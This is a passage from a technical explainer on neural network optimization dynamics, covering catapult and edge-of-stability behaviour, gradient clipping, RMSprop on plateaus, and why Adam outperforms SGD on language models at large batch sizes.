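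w₂ ← w₂ − ηe·w₁

Multiplying the new weights together gives the new error:

e ← e·(1 − ηλ + η²e(1 + e))

While e is small, each step multiplies it by about 1 − ηλ, as on a parabola. If λ is above 2/η, the error changes sign and grows, and the weights bounce between the valley's walls. Unlike on a parabola, the bouncing also changes the curvature. Subtracting the squares of the new weights gives

w₁² − w₂² ← (w₁² − w₂²)·(1 − η²e²)

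Each bounce makes the weights more equal, as long as η|e| is below √2, and so moves them towards a flatter part of the valley. Larger bounces do this faster. The following runs use η = 0.25, which puts the stability threshold at 8, and start near the floor with a loss of 0.0002:

| Starting weights | Starting curvature | Highest loss | Final curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 0.408) | 6.4 | 0.0002 | 6.4 |
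| (3, 0.340) | 9.1 | 0.37, after 17 steps | 6.7 |
| (3.45, 0.296) | 12 | 6.0, after 8 steps | 2.1 |
| (4.5, 0.227) | 20 | unlimited | none, the run diverges |

In the second run, the loss rises nearly 1,900-fold, but after 30 steps it is below its starting value and still falling.

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, call this behaviour the catapult. They analysed a network with one hidden layer of n linear units and, in the simplest case, a single training example with target 0. If f is the network's output and λ is the sum of its squared weights divided by n, each step gives exactly

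f ← f·(1 − ηλ + η²f²/n)

λ ← λ + (ηf²/n)·(ηλ − 4)

The sign of ηλ − 4 determines whether the run can recover. If λ starts below 4/η, every step lowers it and the loss eventually stops growing, but if λ starts above 4/η, every step raises it and the loss diverges. For a wide network with initial curvature λ₀, the catapult therefore occurs at learning rates between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀. In the two-weight model with target 1, the 4/η limit is only approximate.

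Lewkowycz and colleagues found the same three kinds of behaviour in wide, deep networks trained with SGD and squared loss. The upper limit depended mainly on the activation function. For ReLU networks, it was about 12/λ₀ in experiments, a value the theory does not predict.

### Sharpness rises during training

The catapult begins at a point that is already too sharp for the learning rate. Training often starts at a much flatter point and moves towards sharper ones, which Cohen and colleagues call progressive sharpening. They trained a small tanh network on 5,000 images with full-batch gradient descent, at a learning rate so low that the sharpness never reached 2/η. With squared loss, the sharpness rose throughout training, apart from a brief dip at the start. In a larger image classifier following gradient flow, it rose from 6.3 to a peak of about 2,228.

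At a higher learning rate, the sharpness eventually reaches 2/η. With η = 0.01, the small network's sharpness crossed this threshold of 200, and the weights began to oscillate more and more widely along the sharpest direction. At first the oscillations were too small to affect the loss noticeably, but the loss spiked about 215 steps after the crossing.

The sharpness stayed at or just above 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and the run did not diverge. The loss often rose briefly but kept falling over longer periods. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability. In another run, they lowered η from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped near the new value of 2/η, so the learning rate had been limiting it.

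A low enough learning rate avoids this regime entirely but slows training. With cross-entropy loss, training took 3,700 steps at a rate low enough to stay below the threshold and 1,000 steps at a higher rate.

In small-batch SGD, higher learning rates and smaller batches still keep the sharpness lower, but the sharpness does not settle at a particular value.

Researchers still don't fully understand why sharpness rises. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained the same networks with ten optimizers at many learning rates, using batches of 4,096 images. After adjusting for how strongly each optimizer amplifies a steady gradient, they found that sharpness followed nearly the same curve for all ten until it approached the edge of stability. This suggests that progressive sharpening comes from the network and its task, not from the optimizer. The sharpening appeared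 only above a certain learning rate, but every run lasted 200,000 steps, so runs with very low learning rates covered less of the path and may have stopped before it began.

Litman gives a reason why the curvature has to come close to 2/η if the steps stay long. For each step, let d be its length and c the weighted average curvature along it. Adding up the changes in the loss over a whole run gives

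sum of d²·(2/η − c) = 2·(total fall in the loss)

The loss cannot fall below its minimum, so the right-hand side is limited. If the sum of the squared step lengths grows without limit while the loss stays bounded, the average of c, weighted by d², must approach 2/η. If the steps shrink quickly, as they do when gradient descent settles at a minimum, the sum stays finite and the curvature can remain well below 2/η. The formula therefore does not explain why networks become sharper.

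### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why crossing the threshold does not usually lead to divergence. When the weights are a distance x from the centre of an oscillation along the sharpest direction, the oscillation adds about Sx²/2 to the loss, where S is the sharpness. Gradient descent can reduce this extra loss by moving the weights in other directions to where S is smaller. The push towards lower sharpness is proportional to x², so it has the same direction on both sides of the oscillation and does not cancel out.

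Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In simplified form, the equations are

x ← −(1 + ηy)·x

y ← y + η·(α − βx²/2)

Here α is the rate at which ordinary training raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of the gradient of the sharpness. The equations produce a cycle:

1. While x is small, α raises the sharpness steadily.
2. Once y is positive, x changes sign at every step and its size grows exponentially.
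3. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall.
4. When y becomes negative, the oscillation shrinks, and the cycle can begin again.

The smaller the oscillation is when the sharpness crosses the threshold, the higher the spike. A smaller oscillation takes longer to grow, so the sharpness rises further before the correction begins. In the continuous version of these equations, an oscillation that starts at 1% of the balance level, √(2α/β), peaks at 3.4 times that level, while one that starts at a millionth of the balance level peaks at 5.6 times. The extra loss is proportional to x², so the second spike is about 2.7 times as high as the first.

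Damian and colleagues proved that gradient descent then stays close to a smoother path, which lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. This path is restricted in only two directions, so training can continue in all the others. The proof covers a limited number of steps and assumes that ordinary training raises the sharpness, that only one direction is unstable, and that the higher derivatives of the loss are well behaved.

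The predictions closely matched experiments on small fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks. In some other runs, especially with logistic loss, the condition on the fourth derivative failed, and more general equations were needed. When several directions became unstable, training looked much more chaotic.

### Taking the turn in smaller steps

*Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) models full-batch gradient descent with separate equations for the centre, direction and size of its oscillation. The centre follows the average of the gradients at the two ends of the oscillation. When the oscillation grows quickly, this average changes direction sharply, and a full-size step can overshoot the turn.

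The model lets each step of the centre be split into several shorter ones while the threshold stays at 2/η. Lowering the learning rate would also shorten the steps, but it would raise the threshold. In a three-layer network trained on 400 images, splitting each step into eight suppressed the loss spike at the onset of the edge of stability, and the sharpness still settled near 2/η. At η = 0.4, ordinary gradient descent diverged, but a version that split each step into four kept training. That version diverged at about η = 0.5.

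Marion concludes that the onset spike comes from the length of the steps and is not a necessary part of self-stabilization. Starting with a larger oscillation also reduced the spike, as the equations of Damian and colleagues predict. The model's derivation is heuristic, and the experiments used at most 1,000 images, so it is not yet clear whether the remedy would work in large training runs.

### Oscillation without growth

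An oscillation can also stop growing while the curvature is still above the threshold. In the two-weight model with η = 1.1, the threshold is 1.82, so even the flattest minimum, with a curvature of 2, is unstable. Gradient descent can alternate forever between (1.116, 1.116) and (0.815, 0.815), with losses of about 0.03 and 0.06. This oscillation is stable, so nearby runs converge to it. Litman proved that in two-layer linear networks with a single strongest component in the target, such oscillations first appear at the threshold. Their size grows roughly as the square root of the amount by which η exceeds its critical value, regardless of the network's width.

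*A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Gan, 2026) extends this analysis to networks whose minima form a continuous surface. A coefficient calculated from the second, third and fourth derivatives of the loss shows whether the oscillation across this surface settles at a stable size. If it does, the weights also drift along the surface towards lower sharpness.

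Gan proved that gradient descent with η exactly 2 divided by the sharpness at the chosen minimum converges from any starting point close enough to that minimum, if the coefficient is positive. The theorem requires a single sharpest direction, a sharpness that changes along the surface of minima, and a loss that curves upwards in every direction away from that surface. In the two-weight model, every minimum meets these conditions except the flattest ones, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The theorem doesn't specify how close the start has to be, and in practical networks the coefficient has so far been observed, but not proved, to be positive.

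The size at which the oscillation stops growing also affects where training ends. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, point out that simple models such as matrix factorization often finish with a curvature well below 2/η, whereas deep networks finish just below it. The two-weight run that started with a curvature of 9.1 also finished well below its threshold, at 6.7 compared with 8.

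To reproduce what happens in deep networks, Zhu and colleagues constructed a simple function, which Gan gives as (w₁²w₂² − 1)². Dividing it by 8 makes the curvature along its valley floor the same as in the original two-weight model. With η = 0.25 and the same starting curvature of 9.1, the product w₁w₂ soon alternates between about 0.78 and 1.13. This oscillation reduces the difference between the squared weights by only about 0.15% per step, so the curvature falls slowly and stops just under 8. In the original model, the oscillation becomes much larger and carries the weights well past the threshold.

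### Spikes with mini-batches

With mini-batches, the factor that multiplies the error changes from step to step. In *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Gess and Heydecker (2026) analysed this for a wide network with one hidden layer, trained by SGD on one example at a time. Each example has a single number s as input and a target of 0, so the error equals the output. While the output is not too large, a step on an example with input s multiplies the output by 1 − ηλs², where λ is the same measure of the weights as in the catapult model.

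A long run multiplies many such factors together, so the outcome depends on their average logarithm:

G = average of ln|1 − ηλs²|

The theorem for linear units assumes that ηλs² is below 4 for every example. There are then three main cases:

- If G is positive, a large spike is almost certain.
- If G is negative but ηλs² exceeds 2 for some example, the output typically shrinks. An unlucky series of examples can still cause a large spike, with a probability that falls only as a power of n/η, where n is the width of the network.
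- If ηλs² is below 2 for every example, no spike can occur.

Full-batch gradient descent can be stable when SGD is not. Suppose 60% of the examples have an input of 1 and the rest have an input of 3, with η = 0.3 and λ = 4/3. Each SGD step multiplies the output by 0.6 or −2.6, depending on the example. G is about 0.076, so in a typical SGD run the output grows by about 8% per step until the run spikes. A full-batch step averages the gradient over all the examples and multiplies the output by −0.68, so full-batch gradient descent converges.

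Full-batch gradient descent can also start a catapult when SGD typically would not. If the inputs are 5.92 for 40% of the examples and 3.74 for the rest, with η = 0.1 and λ = 1, full-batch gradient descent multiplies the output by −1.24, while SGD typically shrinks it by about 17% per step.

Higher curvature doesn't always make a spike more likely. In one of Gess and Heydecker's examples with three different inputs, their formula gives a spike probability of roughly 0.5% at λ = 2.60/η, 24% at 3.14/η and 1% at 3.95/η, for a network with 10¹² hidden units. These are order-of-magnitude estimates because the formula leaves out constant factors. The probability can fall partly because raising λ can bring ηλs² closer to 1 for some training examples, and a step on one of those almost removes the error.

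The analysis also identifies three ways a spike can end. The curvature can fall gradually until the output no longer tends to grow. In a ReLU network, the spike can switch off some hidden units. Or the output can become so large that a previously negligible term cancels most of the growth factor, and the spike collapses in one step.

A collapse can leave the curvature above the threshold, causing another spike. In an example with a single input of 100 and η = 0.01, the threshold for λ is 0.02. Starting from λ = 0.039, the output grows from 0.68 to 159 in six steps. On the next step, the usual factor of −2.67 and the extra term of 2.54 nearly cancel, and the output shrinks to −20. But λ has fallen only to 0.028, so the output grows again. It peaks at 75, and the following step takes λ below the threshold.

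Gess and Heydecker proved that, in the linear model, curvature is exponentially unlikely to fall far without a large spike. ReLU networks whose starting weights meet a special condition behave like two linear networks, and a spike that lowers the curvature in one half can raise it in the other. The theory explains how SGD leaves a sharp region but not how training reaches one, because every target in these models is 0 and nothing is left to learn that could make the network sharper again.

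### Divergence, recovery or hovering

The effect of an oversized step depends on how the curvature changes as the swings grow. On a parabola, the curvature is constant, so training always diverges when the learning rate is above the threshold. In the 50-layer chain, the curvature rises so steeply to the right of the minimum that training can diverge even when the learning rate is below the threshold. In the two-weight model, the curvature can fall quickly enough for training to recover.

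Recovery also depends on how far the learning rate is above the threshold. If it is only slightly above, the oscillation grows slowly enough for the sharpness to fall, but if it is far above, the weights may diverge first. Damian and colleagues suggest that this is why warm-up helps, since each small increase in the learning rate can lower the sharpness a little.

After a recovery, the run may settle or keep oscillating. The catapult in the two-weight model ends at a minimum, where nothing raises the curvature again. In a network that is still learning, the curvature tends to rise, so it returns to the threshold and stays near it.

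One measurement of the sharpness is not enough to tell hovering from divergence. In *The Road Taken*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained a five-layer network with full-batch gradient descent at five learning rates. The median sharpness at the edge ranged from 0.90 to 1.62 times the threshold 2/η and rose with the learning rate. They propose that this happens because the steps do not lie entirely along the sharpest direction. The curvature along the steps, which in Litman's formula also determines whether the loss falls, stayed much closer to the threshold.

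Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, found the same in a small transformer. Several Hessian eigenvalues were 5% to 14% above 2/η, but the curvature along the steps equaled 2/η, and training did not diverge.

Whether a run on the chain diverges depends on its starting point as well as on η. With η = 0.00085, slightly above the limit of 0.0008, a run that starts very close to w = 1 ends up alternating between about 0.997 and 1.002, with a loss of around 0.01. The gentler slope on the left keeps the swings from growing. With η = 0.0004, well below the limit, a run that starts at w = 1.1 diverges.

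## What clipping and adaptive step sizes reveal

The length of a plain SGD step is the learning rate times the gradient norm, so the step is tiny on a plateau and very large on a cliff. If this dependence on the gradient norm causes SGD's failures, removing it should prevent them. Gradient clipping caps the step length on cliffs, and adaptive methods keep steps from becoming tiny on plateaus by dividing them by the recent size of the gradient.

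If clipping or adaptive step sizes improve training, that is imperfect evidence that cliffs or flat regions were the problem. Clipping often allows a higher learning rate, which can speed up training on its own, and adaptive methods change the direction of the step as well as its length.

### Capping the step on a cliff

Pascanu and colleagues proposed clipping as an answer to the steep walls they described in recurrent networks. Their algorithm adds one setting, a threshold c:

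1. Compute the mini-batch gradient g.
2. If the norm of g exceeds c, multiply g by c/‖g‖, which reduces its norm to c.
3. Take the usual step with the result.

Clipping the gradient's norm at c limits each step to a length of ηc, where η is the learning rate. It doesn't change the step's direction, so the step still points downhill for the current mini-batch. Tomas Mikolov had earlier capped each entry of the gradient separately, which can change the direction, but the two versions behaved similarly in practice.

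The 50-layer chain shows how the choice of threshold matters. These runs start on the cliff at w = 1.1 with η = 0.0004:

| Threshold c | Longest step | Weight after one step | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | unlimited | −247 | divergence |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 28 million steps to reach 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.008 | 1.092 | within 0.002 of the minimum after 13 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.00004 | 1.09996 | about 2,500 steps to reach the minimum |

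A threshold of 1,000 prevents divergence but still moves the weight onto the plateau. A threshold of 20 works well because the gradient's magnitude never exceeds about 13 on the smooth side, between w = 0 and w = 1, so clipping acts only on the cliff. Pascanu and colleagues similarly suggest basing the threshold on the average gradient norm over many updates. In their experiments, training was not very sensitive to the exact value.

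Clipping the gradient at 20 does not help a run that starts at w = 0.5, where the gradient is about 10⁻¹³. Comparing clipped and unclipped SGD therefore tests for cliffs but provides little information about plateaus.

### The first experiments

Pascanu and colleagues tested clipping on recurrent networks that predicted the next notes in music and the next character in English text. The music scores in the table are negative log-likelihoods per time step, and the text scores are bits per character. Lower is better for both.

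| Data | SGD, training / test | SGD with clipping, training / test |
|---|---|---|
| Piano-midi.de (music) | 6.87 / 7.56 | 6.81 / 7.53 |
| Nottingham (music) | 3.67 / 3.80 | 3.21 / 3.48 |
| MuseData (music) | 8.25 / 7.11 | 6.54 / 7.00 |
| Penn Treebank (text) | 1.46 / 1.50 | 1.34 / 1.42 |

Clipping lowered both training and test error in every case, so it seems to have helped SGD fit the data, not just prevented overfitting. The benefit ranged from almost nothing on the piano pieces to a large drop in training error on MuseData.

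The music comparison used the same learning rate with and without clipping, but in the text comparison a search over settings chose 0.001 without clipping and 0.01 with it. One would expect this difference if occasional steep regions had forced SGD to take short steps everywhere. It also means that clipping may have helped the text model mainly by letting it take larger steps where the loss surface is not steep.

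Exploding and vanishing gradients are easier to tell apart in the earlier task, where the network must output the order of two symbols. Clipping raised the success rate on short sequences, but beyond 20 steps SGD also needed the penalty that preserved the error signal. With both clipping and the penalty, a single network trained on sequences of 50 to 200 steps could handle sequences of up to 400.

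The same penalty barely helped the text model predict the next character, lowering the test score from 1.42 to 1.41 bits. It helped more when the model had to predict the fifth character ahead, which presumably depends more on distant context, lowering the score from 3.89 to 3.74. Clipping prevents a huge step from ruining what the network has learned, but it cannot restore information missing from the gradient.

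### Curvature that grows with the gradient

The usual guarantee for gradient descent needs a fixed bound on the curvature, which the chain does not have. Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Why Gradient Clipping Accelerates Training*, replaced the assumption with a weaker one, called (L₀, L₁)-smoothness:

largest curvature in magnitude ≤ L₀ + L₁ · (gradient norm)

The curvature can now be arbitrarily large, provided the gradient is large too. The chain satisfies this condition at every w with L₀ = 2,500 and L₁ = 150.

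The condition explains why limiting the length of each step protects training. Where the gradient is large, it can grow by a factor of at most about e (2.7) over a distance of 1/L₁, so a step that covers only a fraction of this distance ends before the gradient has changed too much. Clipping enforces such a limit, whereas a fixed learning rate takes the longest steps where the gradient changes fastest.

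To state the results, let Δ be the loss at the start minus the lowest possible loss, and let M be the largest gradient norm anywhere the loss is no higher than at the start. The number of full-gradient steps needed to reach a point with a gradient norm of ε is as follows:

| Method | Bound on the number of steps |
|---|---|
| Clipped | at most 20L₀Δ/ε² + 20·max(1, L₁²)·Δ/L₀ |
| Fixed learning rate | at most 4(L₀ + L₁M)·Δ/ε² |
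| Fixed learning rate, worst function | at least about L₁MΔ/(8ε²(ln M + 1)) |

A fixed learning rate has to be small enough to be safe at the steepest point, where the gradient norm is M, and this slows the method everywhere. The bound for clipping does not depend on M. With L₀ = L₁ = 1 and M = 1 million, the fixed-rate method can need at least 400 times as many steps as the clipped one for small ε. With M = 1,000, the bounds no longer prove that clipping is faster.

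These worst-case results leave the dependence on ε unchanged at 1/ε². Orvieto and colleagues describe the gain as a constant factor under uncommon assumptions, and doubt that it is strong enough to explain the success of adaptive methods. The comparison is less certain for mini-batch gradients, where Zhang and colleagues have upper bounds for both methods but no matching lower bound for SGD.

To test whether real networks satisfy the condition, Zhang and colleagues estimated the local curvature and the gradient norm at many points during the training of two networks. The curvature and the gradient norm rose and fell together in an LSTM language model trained with a learning rate of 30 and a clipping threshold of 0.25, but not in a 20-layer image classifier trained in the standard way, with momentum and no clipping.

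The difference depended on the optimizer as well as the network. When Zhang and colleagues trained the image classifier with clipping and a high learning rate, the correlation appeared too. When they trained the language model without clipping, they had to lower the learning rate to 2, and the correlation became much weaker. They suggest that clipping lets a run pass safely through regions of high curvature, while an unclipped run either diverges there or needs a learning rate that keeps it out of them.

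If an ordinary SGD run meets no cliffs, that is only weak evidence that the surface has none nearby, because people who tune the learning rate discard the runs that hit them. Steep regions also don't necessarily prevent SGD from training well. The image classifier trained successfully without showing the correlation, although clipped SGD lowered its training loss faster and reached about the same test accuracy as SGD with momentum.

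### The price of clipping noisy gradients

Clipping the full gradient shortens some steps without changing their direction. With mini-batches, clipping can change the average direction of the steps because it shrinks large gradients but not small ones.

Suppose a tenth of the training examples have the loss (x − 10)²/2 and the rest have x²/2. The average loss has its minimum at x = 1. Near that point, SGD on single examples gets many small gradients that pull x down towards 0 and a few gradients of about −9 that pull it up. Clipping with a threshold of 1 cuts the large gradients to −1, so the pulls balance on average at x = 0.11. A threshold of 5 moves the balance point to 0.56, and a threshold of 9 or more removes the bias away from the minimum. Lowering the learning rate doesn't remove it, since that shrinks all the steps by the same factor.

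Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, worked out how large this bias can be. If the gradient noise has a standard deviation of at most σ, clipped SGD can get the true gradient norm down to roughly

min(σ, σ²/c)

and for some functions no lower. In their experiments with a noisy quadratic and a simple classifier, smaller learning rates brought unclipped SGD closer to the minimum, but clipped SGD stopped improving. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the noise in any single gradient never exceeds a fixed limit, and Koloskova and colleagues point out that one outlier in the data can make such a limit very large.

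The bias limits clipping as a remedy. A threshold low enough to clip every gradient would make all the steps equally long, so the weight would cross a plateau as fast as it descends a cliff. On the chain, a threshold of c = 10⁻¹⁴ with a learning rate of η = 10¹² gives steps of 0.01, and the weight gets from 0.5 to 1 in 50 steps. But the chain has only one training example. In a noisy problem, such a low threshold makes every mini-batch move the weights the same distance, regardless of the size of its gradient, and the bias can be as large as the noise.

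### How RMSprop crosses a plateau

RMSprop keeps a running average v of the squared gradient for each weight, and divides by its square root:

v ← βv + (1 − β)g²

w ← w − ηg/√v

If the gradient stays constant, √v approaches its magnitude and the step length approaches η, however small the gradient is. On the plateau of the chain, the gradient grows as the weight moves, so v, which includes older and smaller gradients, lags behind g², and the steps are longer than η. Because v is always at least (1 − β)g², each step is at most η/√(1 − β), or about 3.2η for β = 0.9.

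These limits do not depend on depth. With η = 0.01 and v starting at zero, RMSprop takes 16 steps to move the shared weight from 0.5 to 1 in both a 50-layer and a 500-layer chain. Plain gradient descent with η = 0.0004 needs about 3×10¹⁴ steps to do the same with 50 layers. Orvieto and colleagues made the same argument for the chain with separate weights and confirmed in simulations that the number of steps does not grow with depth.

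RMSprop can overshoot the minimum because its steps remain long there even though the gradient is small. In the 50-layer run, the sixteenth step takes the weight past the minimum to 1.002 and the next takes it back to about 0.98, so the learning rate has to fall before the weight can settle. Orvieto and colleagues lowered the learning rate over time for this reason.

The speed also depends on the small constant, often 10⁻⁸, that programs usually add to √v to avoid dividing by zero. At w = 0.5 the gradient is far smaller than this constant, so the constant dominates the sum and RMSprop acts like plain gradient descent with a learning rate of a million. The crossing then takes about 117,000 steps instead of 16.

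Random noise is much less effective than adaptive step sizes at helping gradient descent escape flat regions. Orvieto and colleagues compared the two on a chain of ten weights, each drawn between −0.2 and 0.2, which made the initial gradients about 10⁻⁸. RMSprop, which adapts its step sizes, escaped in fewer than 100 steps. Moderate noise helped gradient descent, but gradient descent was still orders of magnitude slower than RMSprop at every noise level and stable learning rate they tried. The difference was smaller when they drew the weights between −1 and 1, which made the surface less flat.

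RMSprop also trained much larger networks on which SGD stalled, including the narrow 128-layer ReLU network and a 500-layer image classifier without normalization or residual connections. A poorly chosen learning rate probably doesn't explain SGD's failure on the 128-layer network, because SGD's best rate, 0.0001, was well inside the range that Orvieto and colleagues searched.

Orvieto and colleagues ran an even better test by changing the loss surface and keeping the optimizer the same. When they widened the 128-layer network from 32 to 128 units per layer, the gradients and curvature no longer vanished at the start of training, and plain SGD trained the network. This is some of the most direct evidence that flatness, rather than depth itself, had stopped SGD.

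### The gap between Adam and SGD in language models

Adam combines RMSprop's division with momentum, and it has been the standard optimizer for transformers almost from the beginning. Researchers have reported that transformers barely train with SGD. Residual connections and normalization remove most of the initial flatness in transformers, so plateaus and cliffs may not explain this difficulty. Recent experiments suggest that the gap between Adam and SGD depends heavily on batch size.

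*Is your batch size the problem?* (Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto, 2025) trained a language model with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens, using three batch sizes. The learning rate and momentum were tuned for both optimizers, and SGD used momentum and clipping. The table gives the perplexity on new text, which is the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss per token. A perplexity of 30 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing between 30 equally likely tokens.

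| Sequences per batch | Steps | Adam | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | about 40,000 | 28.8 | 30.8 |
| 256 | about 9,900 | 28.2 | 33.1 |
| 1,024 | about 2,500 | 29.4 | 65.9 |

SGD's loss was higher by 0.07 at the smallest batch size and by 0.81 at the largest. Every run used the same number of tokens, so runs with larger batches took fewer steps. In a second set of experiments, Srećković and colleagues varied the batch size and the number of steps separately, and SGD caught up when it was given more steps. They concluded that SGD can still optimize with large batches but is very slow, because a larger batch hardly increases its progress per step.

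They then trained two larger models with small batches. A model with 410 million parameters ran for 500,000 steps with 8 sequences per batch, and one with a billion parameters ran for 850,000 steps with 16 per batch. SGD finished ahead of Adam on both models.

These wins may partly reflect Adam's settings. The experiments kept β₂, its averaging parameter for squared gradients, at 0.95 throughout, so a squared gradient's weight in the average halved every 13 or 14 steps. With 8 sequences of 2,048 tokens per batch, that half-life is only about 220,000 tokens.

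Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, found that a fixed β₂ makes Adam perform worse at small batch sizes. They recommend adjusting β₂ so that Adam averages squared gradients over the same number of tokens at any batch size. A β₂ of 0.95 at a batch size of 512 then becomes 0.9999 at a batch size of 1. They repeated an earlier experiment in which batches of 16 and 32 had done worse than batches of 128 and 256, and this adjustment alone removed the difference.

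### Plain SGD with one sequence at a time

Marek and colleagues also tested SGD without momentum, down to a batch size of 1. They tuned four optimizers on a model with 30 million active parameters, at batch sizes from 1 to 4,096. All four did best with the smallest batches, where they reached similar losses, and the differences between them grew with the batch size.

In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, plain SGD with a batch size of 1 matched AdamW with a batch size of 512. However, SGD used the best of four learning rates, while AdamW used the published settings for a model of that size because tuning it would have taken too much compute. Adam with a batch size of 1 did better than both. When Marek and colleagues tuned the learning rate of every optimizer on a smaller model with 124 million parameters, plain SGD did slightly worse than the others.

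Plain SGD can train a modern transformer with over a billion parameters to a loss close to that of an adaptive method, so the loss surface of a language model is not simply too flat or too steep for SGD. Because the average loss has the same surface at every batch size, an explanation based on the surface's shape must also account for why SGD has more difficulty with it when batches are large.

### A speed limit that larger batches do not raise

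Marek and colleagues suggest that large batches make SGD overshoot in directions of high curvature. With a fixed amount of text, a run with large batches takes fewer steps, so each step must be longer to cover the same distance. Longer steps rely on the gradient further from where SGD measured it.

Srećković and colleagues studied a narrow valley, a quadratic with nine curvatures ranging from 1 to 5,000. The steepest direction limits the step size η to less than 0.0004, so the distance to the minimum along the flattest direction shrinks by less than 0.04% per step. More than a third of that distance remains after 2,500 steps, and practically none after 40,000. A larger batch reduces the noise in the gradient but cannot raise this limit.

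In the language-model runs, too, SGD seems to have reached a limit on the learning rate. Between batch sizes of 64 and 1,024, Adam's best learning rate rose fivefold, while SGD's stayed the same and its best momentum fell. Without clipping, SGD diverged at large batch sizes but did just as well at small ones. Clipping also took effect more often with large batches. Unlucky batches probably don't explain this, because averaging over more examples makes them rarer.

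Adam gains from larger batches in another way, which is easiest to see in sign descent, a simplified relative that moves every weight by exactly η in the direction opposite to its gradient's sign. If the true gradient for a weight is g and the noise from a single example is normal with standard deviation σ, the average sign for a batch of B examples is

erf(√(B/2)·g/σ)

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. For g/σ = 0.01, the average sign is 0.008 with one example, 0.06 with 64 and 0.25 with 1,024. A small batch gets the sign right only slightly more than half the time, so most of the steps cancel. Until the sign becomes reliable, four times as many examples give twice the progress per step. The average SGD step is −ηg at any batch size.

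Srećković and colleagues use this calculation to explain why only adaptive methods speed up with large batches. The calculation assumes a simple kind of noise and describes sign descent, so it is only suggestive evidence about Adam. It also fits the valley explanation, since in both, SGD's progress depends mainly on the number of steps and on how large η can be.

### Rare words

Differences in word frequency make the curvature of a language model's loss uneven. A word that makes up a small fraction p of the text contributes to the average loss in proportion to p. If each word had its own weight, the gradient and curvature for that weight would both be proportional to p, and a word 10,000 times rarer than another would need 10,000 times as many SGD steps. Adam divides each gradient by its recent size, so p largely cancels out of the update.

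*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) argues that Adam does better than SGD on language models mainly because some words are far more common than others. The loss on rare words falls much more slowly under SGD than under Adam. The same gap appears with other kinds of data and other networks when some classes are far more common than others, and it disappears when the classes are balanced. In 2023, Kunstner and other colleagues had found that the gap persists when training uses the full gradient, which is evidence against the older idea that Adam does better because it copes better with extreme mini-batch noise.

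Srećković and colleagues tested whether imbalanced token frequencies explain the gap between SGD and Adam by splitting the tokens into ten groups by frequency. With a batch size of 1,024, SGD did worse than Adam on every group, and the gap was largest for the rarest tokens. With a batch size of 64, SGD had no such extra difficulty with rare tokens, although the text was just as imbalanced. They conclude that imbalance alone does not produce a gap.

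That is correct, but the imbalance in word frequencies and the batch size could together explain SGD's slow progress. If SGD needs many steps to learn rare words, a run with 16 times as many steps has much more time to learn them. The imbalance would then create the slow directions, and the large batch would leave too few steps to make progress along them.

*Why Transformers Need Adam* (2024) instead looks for the cause in the architecture, and argues that curvature differs greatly between parts of a transformer. Srećković and colleagues tested this on their nine-curvature quadratic by dividing the nine directions into three groups and mixing those within each group. In one version, curvatures were similar within each group but differed between groups, as they might across the parts of a transformer. In the other, each group contained one small, one medium and one large curvature.

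Adam's advantage was largest when the curvatures within each group were similar. Adam uses a separate scale for each weight, which works well if the curvatures that affect the weight are similar, but no single scale suits a weight that mixes steep and flat directions. However, larger batches helped Adam in both versions and did not help SGD in either, so differences between parts of the network cannot be the whole explanation.

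### The length of the step or its direction

If SGD trails Adam at large batch sizes because its steps have the wrong length, giving it Adam's step lengths should close the gap. Srećković and colleagues tested this with grafting, which takes the direction of each step from one optimizer and its length from another. They used a batch size of 1,024 and retuned the learning rate for each combination.

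Steps with Adam's direction and SGD's length trained about as well as Adam, while steps with SGD's direction and Adam's length did about as badly as SGD. This is strong evidence against the simple form of the geometric explanation, which says that SGD does worse than Adam because its step length is tied to the gradient norm. The results also explain why ordinary clipping, which changes only the length, keeps SGD from diverging at large batch sizes but doesn't make it train nearly as well as Adam.

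The result does not show that uneven gradients are harmless. A step's direction determines how far each weight moves relative to the others. If the gradients in one layer are a thousand times smaller than in the next, an SGD step barely changes the first layer, and lengthening the whole step would change the second far too much. The 50-layer chain with an added bias had this problem with only two parameters, since no learning rate suited both.

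Another experiment fits this interpretation. Srećković and colleagues capped the largest 10% of entries in SGD's momentum at every step, which changes the direction of the update. This closed part of the gap. The capped entries came from throughout the network, but most often from the normalization layers.

*Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Language Models* (2024) kept adaptive scaling only for the normalization layers and the final layer, and used SGD for everything else. This closed most of the gap between SGD and fully adaptive training, so in that setting the great majority of a transformer's weights did not need an adaptive method.

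The small batches that suit plain SGD are impractical for most large training runs. Training a leading model uses thousands of processors at once, and Marek and colleagues estimate that using them efficiently can require batches of many millions of tokens. On a single device, a few thousand tokens per batch may be enough. Memory is often the tighter limit there, and plain SGD saves a good deal of it by storing only the weights and the current gradient, while Adam stores two extra numbers for every weight.

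## Loss spikes in large language models as a test of the cliff explanation

During the weeks or months it takes to train a large language model, the loss sometimes jumps. Some of these loss spikes fade within a few steps, but others ruin the model unless engineers return to a checkpoint, a copy of the run saved before the spike. A step onto a cliff would look much the same on the loss curve, so the curve alone can't show whether a cliff caused a spike.

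Nearly all large runs use AdamW or a similar optimizer, so their loss spikes are poor evidence about plain SGD. Researchers can still use the spikes to test whether the loss surfaces of large models have cliffs near the path that training takes.

### What a cliff would predict

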